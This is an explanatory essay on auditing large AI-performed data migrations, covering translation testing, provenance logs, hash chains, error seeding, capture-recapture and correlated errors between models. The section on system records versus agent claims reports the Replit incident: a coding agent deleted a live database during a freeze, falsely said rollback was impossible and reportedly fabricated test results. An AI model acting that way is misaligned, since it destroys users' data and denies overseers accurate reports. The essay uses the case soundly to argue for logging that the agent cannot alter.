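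Researchers at Intel have tried to close this gap for programs written in C. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes their tool, which translates C into Rust as part of a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The tool translates one function or data structure at a time, or a small group if they depend on one another. It wraps each new piece so that the remaining C code can still call it, then runs the tests on the mixture of C and Rust. If a test fails, it translates the latest piece again from scratch. This makes errors much easier to locate than if the whole program were translated before testing, when any of a million lines could be responsible.

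They tried the tool on 80 small C projects, with and without feedback from expert-written tests during the translation.

| Model | Tests passed without feedback | Projects passing every test | Tests passed with feedback | Projects passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | 63 of 80 | 92.1% | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 73 of 80 | 99.4% | 75 of 80 |

With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 99.4% of the tests, but five of its 80 projects (6%) had at least one failure. The number of tests also varied widely between projects, and some had only one, so passing every test is much stronger evidence of correctness for some projects than for others.

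For programs without good tests, the researchers had an agent based on Claude Mythos Preview write them. The agent worked on 68 C libraries and had no part in the translation. It ran the original C code to get the expected results. The tests were meant to run every branch, meaning each path the program can take at a decision such as an "if". They covered a median of 91% of branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. In two libraries with low coverage, the agent had correctly stopped early because the public functions couldn't reach the remaining branches.

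These tests worked no worse than the expert-written tests as feedback for the translator. However, the projects had at most 3,500 lines each, and a generated test may check very little. Anthropic recommends first running any generated test suite on deliberately broken code to confirm that the suite fails.

The Intel researchers also tried a large translation without using any tests. The tool converted about 112,000 lines from a C program built on libgit2, a library for version control, for roughly $2,500. The Rust code compiled and met the compiler's rules for memory safety. The help command worked, but others crashed immediately, including `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file. In one place, the new code compared the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents, so the comparison was always false. As in Bun's port, the model also left some functions as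 stubs, because the only check was the compiler, which accepts stubs.

A developer repaired the program with another agent in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model costs. Afterwards, its `git blame` gave exactly the same output as the original's on Git's own source code. That differential test covers only one command on one collection of files. The crashes had been easy to notice, but it would have taken a comparison to find a command that ran and printed a wrong name.

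High branch coverage doesn't guarantee that a comparison will find such errors either. Suppose the customer-record converter tries to read each date month-first and switches to day-first only if that fails. Two test dates from the branch office, 04/04/2021 and 25/04/2021, are enough to reach 100% branch coverage. The converter reads both correctly, so the comparison finds no difference, but the converter still reads 03/04/2021 as 4 March instead of 3 April.

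## Recording how each output was made

Differential testing, a random sample or a customer complaint can reveal one wrong date among the ten million records. The company then needs to find the other records that went wrong for the same reason, which a provenance log makes possible.

### Where a value came from and why it is there

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance for database query results. Where-provenance is the place in the source from which a query extracted a value. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the value appears in the result.

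*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel website. A query lists every agency that offers boat tours, with its phone number. The number for an agency called BayTours comes from one cell in the table of agencies. BayTours's row in that table, together with either of its two boat tours in another table, is enough to put it on the list, so it would stay there if someone deleted one of the tours.

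An auditor who finds a stranger's telephone number in a customer record can use the where-provenance to identify the cell the number came from. The why-provenance is more useful for a record that merged a mother with her daughter, because it includes both original records.

An auditor can also describe the process, using the standard vocabulary in *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C. It has terms for entities (such as the old and new records), activities (the conversion) and agents (people, organisations or software that bear some responsibility). The instructions are a plan, and the new record is a derivation of the old one. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents, linking each tool run and model call to its inputs, its outputs and the agent responsible for it.

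W3C's document notes that a result isn't necessarily derived from everything used in the process that made it. A painter may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas. Similarly, a log can show that a model received an old record and then wrote a new one, but not that the new record's credit limit came from the old one.

Asking the model which sentences it used is also unreliable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a test in which three older models named the sentences behind their answers, and the main model was then asked the same question with only those sentences. It reached the same answer in 65%, 74% and 53% of cases. The paper's own method, BLIP, keeps a passage only if the model gives the same answer from it alone, and trims it until removing any further sentence would change the answer. This costs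 about as much as the original query. A reviewer can use the passage to see where to look in a long document, but it can't confirm that the answer is correct. If a model always misreads 1,500 as 15,000, the line containing 1,500 will pass the test because the model will repeat the error.

### A log entry for one customer

The table shows what a usable entry could contain.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
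|---|---|---|
| Old and new identifiers | Row 2,118 of the branch's file, now customer 7712045 | Trace a record in either direction, including merges and splits |
| Hashes of input and output | Two 32-byte fingerprints | Confirm which version of the data the entry describes |
| Code version and path | Converter 1.3, month-first rule | Find everything the same rule handled |
| Model version and settings | Version name, randomness setting | Separate records from before and after an update |
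| Instructions | Hash of the exact text the model received | Find records made under a faulty or incomplete instruction |
| Tool calls | Read record, call model, write record | Locate the step that introduced an error |
| Batch and time | Batch 41, 02:13 | Find records that shared a temporary fault |
| Checks and their versions | "Valid date", version 2, passed | Find records that a faulty check let through |

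When a model's output determines the next step, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends also recording any confidence estimate, the rule that turned the output into an action, and the action itself.

The entry should refer to the instructions that the model actually received, because these can change during a long job. Agents condense the earlier part of a session to save space and may lose instructions in the process. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark on which condensing kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Suppose the company had told the agent that the branch writes the day first, and the agent lost this rule halfway through. The original instruction file would still contain the rule. Only a record of each model input would show when it disappeared, and every branch record the agent processed after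 that point would be suspect.

An entry like this takes up little space. The full logging system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) used 512 bytes per event. At one event per record, ten million records would need about 5 gigabytes, half the size of the data. The median event took 48 microseconds to log, which comes to eight minutes for ten million events. But every hundredth event triggered about 30 milliseconds of extra cryptographic work, which would add 50 minutes unless it ran in the background. Four events per record would quadruple both the storage and the time.

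Most of a log's size comes from text. Copying four kilobytes of instructions into each of ten million entries would take 40 gigabytes, so it's better to store each version of the instructions once and put only its hash in the entries. The structured fields need even less space. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) notes that when a step turns each row into exactly one row, row *i* of the output comes from row *i* of the input. One description of the step then covers every record. For other steps, the log must also list which rows a join combined or a filter kept.

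### From one wrong date to all 150

A log doesn't detect wrong values by itself. If the converter swapped the day and month in a date, the log entry would still be accurate, because the converter did read that record, apply its month-first rule and produce a valid date. The entry would look the same for 03/04/2021 from an office that writes the month first, where the converted date would be correct.

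Suppose a customer of the branch office complains that her account opened on 3 April, not 4 March. The auditor looks up her entry and finds that the date came from the branch's old file and was converted by the month-first rule. The mistake might affect every record that the rule handled, or only those in this file. To find out, the auditor checks ten ambiguous dates from other files and ten from this one against the paper forms. The dates from the other files are right and those from this file are wrong, so the rule fails on this branch's file.

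The auditor then searches the log for all records from the file and finds 5,000. In 164 of them, the converter applied the month-first rule to a numeric date. About 14 of these are dates like 04/04/2021, which give the same date in either order, and the other 150 are the errors. The auditor has found all the errors after looking up 21 dates, including the customer's.

If the new records had a reliable field for the branch, the auditor could have done much of this without a log. The log matters more if the migration dropped the old file names, or if customers with wrong dates have since moved to another branch.

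The log helps much less with the 50 scattered errors. The entry for the credit limit that became 15,000 lists the same model version and instructions as millions of correct records. Searching for records that share them returns nearly the whole collection, where the error rate is still about 5 per million.

Records of how each output was made could sometimes help an auditor find related errors. If a wrong telephone number in one customer's record belonged to the customer the model had processed just before, the auditor could search for other numbers copied from neighbouring records. If several errors came from the same model version or batch, the outputs from that version or batch would make a good stratum for further sampling. But someone has to find several scattered errors before such a pattern becomes visible.

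### Undoing and repeating the work

Once the auditor knows the cause, the company can rerun the date conversion on the branch's file, reading the day first. Exactly 150 dates should change, and any other change is a new error.

An agent's work is hard to undo. A hash can identify the old version of a record but can't restore it, so the company has to keep the old data too. It also shouldn't restore whole records, because that would erase any new address a customer has reported since the migration. Restoring the data won't recall letters the new system may already have sent, or correct wrong dates it may have passed to other systems.

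*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a test failure caused by leftover data on a platform where agents write software. One event log sat outside the workspace that the platform cleans up between attempts, and it collected 21 events over four hours and six runs of a check. A test that required a single event then failed because the log still held events from earlier runs, although the component being tested was correct.

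A common objection to logging is that nobody can replay a model's work exactly. An ordinary converter will normally produce the same output from the same input and settings, but a model may not. Shaikh and colleagues write that replaying an agent's task "recovers position but not behaviour". Their platform therefore records each check result with hashes of the files, the software environment and the check itself. If two results with identical hashes disagree, the platform sets the evidence aside instead of trying again.

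The objection matters less if the company has saved the model's outputs. An auditor can feed a saved output back into the surrounding programs and repeat every step except the model call, which is enough to reconstruct what happened. Rerunning the model produces new output that needs its own checks, but it can help with diagnosis. If the model turns a record's 1,500 into 15,000 in 95 of 100 attempts, something in the record probably triggers the error and may appear in other records too. If the error happens once in 100 attempts, there may be nothing further to find.

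### What a hash-chained log proves

An append-only log lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. A hash chain makes it possible to detect someone who gets around that rule. Each entry *e* receives a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of data. If someone edits entry 5,000, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 5,001. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which a program recalculates every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

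Someone with full control of the log could edit an entry and recalculate all the later hashes in minutes at most. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that only a copy of the latest hash, stored elsewhere, can reveal such a rewrite.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash-chained log of 10,000 events by tampering with it at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and deletion of the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. It also missed all ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Sealing the events in batches fixed the first problem, and publishing a hash of each batch on a blockchain fixed the second. At their projected price of $2.30 per 100,000 events, this would cost about $230 for ten million events.

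Most companies probably don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. A contractor that runs the agents could also send the company the latest hash every day.

Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody has altered an entry since it was logged. If an agent writes "compared with the source, no differences" without making the comparison, the chain will preserve that false statement. The chain also can't reveal an action that was never logged. The company can partly check for gaps by confirming that every old and new record has an entry.

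### Records from the system and claims from the agent

An incident in July 2025 shows why the agent shouldn't write its own log. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

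The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly also fabricated test results. Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but the agent's statement about the rollback was false, and someone who relied on it could have given up on recoverable data.

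The agent also said it had panicked. The model generates such explanations afterwards, and they are weak evidence about the cause. Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran, and the observable result, but not the model's reasoning.

Shah and Kathrotia likewise have the harness, the ordinary code that runs the model's tool calls, write every entry to a store that the agent can't modify. For the customer records, the program that runs a check, rather than the agent that requested it, should therefore log the result.

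But ordinary code can also record things that didn't happen. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a case from a business AI platform. When a user entered a shared workspace, the system was supposed to limit the session to that workspace. Sometimes this step failed, but the interface still returned the standard success code. The audit record then showed a transfer of authority that had never taken place, even though no attacker was involved. The engineers fixed this by making the whole request fail when that step failed.

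If the log hashes the record that an agent sent to a database, and the database then rejects or shortens that record, the log entry will describe a record that doesn't exist. Reading the stored record back and hashing that is safer, but it requires one extra read per record.

### How much better logs help diagnosis

Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 agent runs, half of them with a planted fault, such as a lost instruction or an incomplete rollback. With the full records, a program traced the fault to the exact step in 98.3% of the 120 faulty runs. The rate was 10.8% with a standard tracing format and 16.7% with a log of tool calls alone. Removing the links between each piece of content and its source from the full records lowered the rate from 98.3% to 48.3%, so those links seem to be the most valuable part.

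These results probably overstate the benefit on a real job, because they come from the kinds of faults the log was designed to capture. The branch's date error wouldn't have looked like a fault, since every step worked as its programmer intended.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the record of one safety check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only the relevant one.

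### Private data in the log

A log that contains every prompt and answer is a second copy of the customers' data, and more people may have access to it than to the database. Replacing the data with ordinary hashes is not enough. For example, a century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone with the log could quickly hash them all to find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashing fixed identifiers with a secret key and keeping any full text that auditors need in an encrypted or restricted store.

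Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event separately, so an auditor investigating three events can receive the keys to only those three. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries themselves, and the chain remains verifiable because its hashes don't cover the encrypted contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under European privacy law depends on the circumstances, such as whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

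Deleting the saved inputs and outputs also limits later audits. If the company does this after a year, it can still list which records came from the branch's file and which rule converted them, but it can no longer recover the original 03/04/2021 from the log. Whoever sets the deletion date should first estimate how long errors are likely to stay hidden.

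## Estimating the errors that every check missed

An auditor can use a provenance log to find other errors with the same cause as a known one, but not to count the errors that nobody has found. The company needs an estimate of these residual errors before it retires the old system. It can plant errors and see how many a check catches, or it can compare what two separate checks found. Both methods rely on assumptions about the undiscovered errors, so their estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of it.

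### Planting errors

Suppose the company copies the new records, alters an amount or a telephone number in 100 of them, and runs its AI reviewer on the copy. People then compare the flagged records with the old ones. They find that the reviewer caught 90 of the 100 seeded errors and 45 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, those 45 are 90% of the real errors. There were then about 50, and five are still undetected. In general, if a check catches *s* of *S* seeded errors and *n* real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

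$$\hat N = \frac{S\,n}{s}$$

*Software Quality* (Pfleeger, 1998) traces this method to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills of IBM, who wanted to know how many faults remained in a program.

Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to get correct confidence limits for such estimates. One way is to calculate, for each possible number of real errors, how likely it is that the misses would be split so unevenly between seeded and real errors. Here the 95% interval runs from 46 to 58 real errors, so between one and 13 are undetected. Seeding more errors would narrow the interval only a little. Even if the company knew the sensitivity was exactly 90%, the interval would be 46 to 55, because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewer catches.

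The true number of errors is 200, including 150 swapped dates that the reviewer can't recognise. All the seeded errors were altered amounts and telephone numbers, so the calculation estimated only how many errors of that kind there were. The estimate of 50 was correct for those errors but left out the swapped dates.

Pfleeger suggests basing the seeded errors on records of past errors in similar projects, but notes that projects can differ in unexpected ways. If the company had planted swapped dates, the reviewer would have caught none of them, which would have exposed the blind spot. But the formula would have divided zero by zero and given no estimate of how many real dates were wrong.

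A clean result can be even more misleading. Suppose a check finds all *S* seeded errors and no real ones. If one real error existed and every error were equally easy to find, the chance of finding all the seeded errors before the real one would be 1 in *S* + 1. By this reasoning, 49 seeded errors are enough for 98% confidence that no real errors exist. If the company had already corrected the 50 scattered errors, its reviewer might well find all 49 altered amounts and nothing else. The company would then be 98% confident that the collection had no errors, even though 150 dates were still wrong.

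Some evidence suggests that seeded errors can be realistic. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, Knight and Ammann (1985) studied 17 Pascal programs written separately to do the same job. They made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each ran before failing. According to *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, which summarises the experiment, seeded and real errors were about equally hard to find. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected a real one.

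Seeding can also change how well reviewers detect errors. With 100 seeded errors in a sample of 3,000 records, a reviewer would encounter an error about every 30 records instead of every 50,000. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the seeded errors than of the errors in an ordinary audit.

### Breaking the converter on purpose

Mutation testing plants errors in software automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. A mutant that passes every test reveals a gap in the tests, unless its change makes no difference to the result.

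The tests used in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) ran an average of 94.8% of the branches in the reference programs but caught an average of only 86.1% of the mutants. Some of the surviving mutants were harmless, so the true gap was smaller.

Anthropic's advice to run a migration's tests on deliberately broken code is a simple version of this. The tests should first pass on the original code. The tests for Bun's port missed at least 19 regressions. A mutation score would have given some idea of how many bugs they could miss, at least among the kinds of change the mutation tool makes.

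The company can also mutate its date converter, for example by making it read ambiguous dates day-first instead of month-first. If the mutant's output passes every invariant check, those checks can't distinguish the two readings, so they provide no evidence that month-first was right. The auditor can learn this without knowing the correct date for any record.

The test works less well if the checks include a second converter that also reads dates as month-first. Its output would differ from the mutant's, which would look like a caught bug even though the mutant reads the branch office's dates correctly.

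### Comparing what two checks found

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and see how many in a second catch have tags. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, applies the idea to two people who debug the same program separately.

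Suppose check A finds 60 errors, check B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found half of A's errors, so it probably found about half of all errors, which makes the total about 100:

$$\hat N = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the checks found 80 different errors, so about 20 are unseen. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 87 to 124, so 7 to 44 errors could be unseen. When the overlap is small, a single error can change the estimate a lot. In the Air Force report's example, two people find 20 and 25 of a program's 100 errors. If they find five errors in common, the estimate is correct at 100, but with four it is 125 and with six it is 83.

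The formula assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. If invariants mostly catch wrong amounts and the AI reviewer mostly catches wrong telephone numbers, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. If some errors are hard for both checks to find, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

The second problem is more dangerous and doesn't require a complete blind spot. Suppose 200 errors are split evenly between easy and hard ones, and each check independently catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each check finds 100 errors, and the two overlap on 64 easy ones and 4 hard ones. The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, which implies that 15 errors are unseen when the real number is 68.

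Now suppose neither check can detect the branch office's 150 wrong dates, and each catches 45 of the 50 scattered errors, with 40 in common. The estimated total is 45 × 45 / 40, or about 51 errors. The checks have found 50 between them, so the company would conclude that about one is left, when in fact all 150 wrong dates remain.

Auditors can reduce the bias by sorting errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, as two of the Air Force report's models do. This would correct the estimate in the example with easy and hard errors, but it wouldn't help with the dates, because neither check has found any errors to put in that group.

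### Separately written programs that fail together

The assumption that separate efforts fail independently has a long history in software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two should fail together on about three inputs in a million.

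Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

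Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some students had made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle between the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

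Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have prevented most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

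They also point out in their reply that many of the joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Certain inputs were hard to handle, and different programmers got them wrong in different ways. So two converters that share no code and no obvious bug can still fail on the same records.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle around three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

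Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two better ones could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as most of the faulty programs did alone, because voting removed only the mistakes that the programs didn't share.

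### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across pairs drawn from 71 models, tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

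Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, because they are both usually right. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

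A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Among 130 models, this measure rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. If the same happens with customer records, a reviewing model would be most lenient towards models that make the same mistakes it does.

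Results for code point partly the other way. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. About 66% of pairs of solutions failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than independence would predict, and the overlap was greater on edge cases. But the stronger models' failures were more distinctive. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test. A majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

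Adding more reviewers has limited value for the same reason. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

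For the company, the important figure is how often two checks miss the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that applies here. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share missed by both is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, or two errors out of 200. If their misses had a correlation of 0.36, they would together miss 4.2%, or about eight errors. At worst, both would miss the same 10%, or 20 errors.

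Choosing a more accurate reviewer is likely to help more than choosing one from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models that judged claims as true or false. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For the company, that would reduce the errors that both checks miss from about eight to about seven. In the experiments, the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

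They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor asks both models about two statements, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both statements, they have made a shared error. For the branch office, the auditor could ask whether 03/04/2021 means 4 March and, in a separate session, whether it means 3 April. A model that accepts both can't tell which date is right. But if a model accepts 4 March and rejects 3 April, the test finds no error, even if 3 April is correct.

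### A full audit of the ten million records

The company now runs all its checks. The invariants catch 20% of the errors, a second conversion compared with the first catches 90%, and the AI reviewer catches 90%. If the misses are independent, the number left is

$$200 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.6$$

or about two errors.

But the programmer of the second converter also assumed month-first dates, and the AI reviewer reads them the same way. The 90% rates came from tests on altered amounts and telephone numbers, so they apply only to the 50 scattered errors. Suppose the 40 errors that the invariants catch are all scattered, such as numbers in a new note that don't appear in the old record. The table compares the expected number of errors left after each step.

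| After this step | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if all three checks miss the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 200 | 200 |
| Invariants | 160 | 160 |
| Second conversion | 16 | 151 |
| AI review | 1.6 | 150.1 |

After the first check, the columns are identical. The company can't tell from its sensitivity figures which column it is in, and both estimation methods would point to the wrong one. Seeding and capture-recapture each gave a total of about 50 errors, almost exactly the number the checks have found.

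A random sample of 3,000 records would probably not help either, because it has only a 4% chance of including one of the 150 dates. The stratified search described earlier takes one ambiguous date from each of the 2,000 files, so it is certain to include a wrong date if each office used a single date style. Checking those 2,000 dates against the paper forms takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each, though finding the forms could take much longer.

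The company then uses the provenance log to find the other 149 and corrects all 150 by rerunning the conversion day-first. The expected number of original errors remaining would then be 0.1, so most likely there are none.

The example was built to produce that result, but the company can't see it. It knows that it has corrected 200 errors, but another file could contain a second mistake that nobody has thought of, such as amounts in a different currency. The company has to draw a fresh random sample from the corrected output to get a bound on the remaining errors that doesn't depend on guessing their cause. Even if all 3,000 records in such a sample were correct, the rule of three would still allow about 10,000 wrong records in the whole output.

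The company's best estimate of the number of missed errors is therefore close to zero, provided it has found every shared blind spot, but its 95% upper bound is 10,000, provided the people who check the sample can recognise the errors. A sensible report would give both figures and the condition each depends on.

### What each method contributes

The table uses the company's figures where they are available. The hours assume that a person needs 30 seconds per record.

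| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it allows the company to conclude | Cost for ten million records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Common errors of any kind | Most rare errors | At most 0.1% wrong after 3,000 clean records | 25 hours |
| Directed sample | Clustered errors with a suspected cause | Causes nobody suspected | An error rate for each stratum, if sampled at random | 17 hours for one date per file |
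| AI review | Changes that are visible against the source | Errors that the source doesn't reveal | No bound without human checks | A model call per record and 85 hours checking flags |
| Invariants | Every violation of the stated property | Wrong values that satisfy it | Certainty, but only about that property | Minutes of computing, plus writing the rules |
| Differential testing | Differences between two systems | Errors that both systems make | Agreement on the inputs compared | A second system and time to examine differences |
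| Provenance log | Records that share a known error's cause | The first error | No bound | About 5 gigabytes and an hour of logging |
| Error seeding | Weaknesses in a check | Real errors unlike the seeded ones | An estimate for errors like the seeded ones | One more run of each check |
| Capture-recapture | No new errors | Errors hidden from both checks | An estimated total, often too low | Little beyond keeping separate lists |

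Reports on real migrations rarely include an estimate of the errors that every check missed. Anthropic's account of its ports gives the number of regressions found in Bun after the merge, but no estimate of how many remained. Uber's 99.99% target for its ledger migration was for agreement between two databases, so it didn't cover errors that both contained. The closest measured figure may come from clinical research, where double entry left 0.14% of fields wrong, but people typed that data.

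Teams could produce better figures with little extra work by recording which checks independently found each error. Bun's developers, for example, could compare the regressions that users reported with those that a fuzzer found. Users and fuzzers tend to find different kinds of errors, so the overlap would probably be small and the estimate of missed errors too high. Even a high estimate would help teams decide how much more testing to do.

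### Why testing can't prove a very low error rate

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets out the limits of testing for systems that must almost never fail, such as those allowed one failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Knight and Leveson's million tests corresponded to only about 20 years of operation.

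Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't reduce the amount of testing by combining several less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates, because someone would still have to show that the programs almost never fail together, which takes as much testing as before. The company has the same problem when it multiplies the miss rates of its three checks.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If engineers start with no real knowledge of the failure rate and a system runs for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. For records, if every error rate seems equally likely at the start, the chance that *m* more records are all correct after *n* clean ones is

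$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 3,000 clean records, the chance that the next 3,000 are all clean is 50%, and the chance that all 9,997,000 remaining records are clean is 0.03%.

The usual reply is that people always have some prior knowledge of a system and never rely on testing alone. A bulk transformation is also easier to assess than an aircraft because the job is finite. The company doesn't have to predict how its converter will handle future records, and it can compare every copied field with the original. For those fields, keyed hashes rule out practically all errors without sampling. The problem remains for fields that had to change, because no program can determine their correct values.

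Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proposed a way to use proofs when estimating how often two safeguards both fail. They considered a safety system with two parts, one tested and the other simple enough that it might be perfect. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second isn't perfect. This bound doesn't require showing that the two parts fail independently. If the AI reviewer misses 10% of errors and there is a 5% chance that a formally verified check has any flaw, at most 0.5% of errors should escape both.

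However, someone has to justify the 5%, and the most likely flaw in a verified check is a wrong specification. A reviewer working from the same specification, which wrongly lists the branch office's dates as month-first, will miss the same 150 errors, so its miss rate isn't 10% either.
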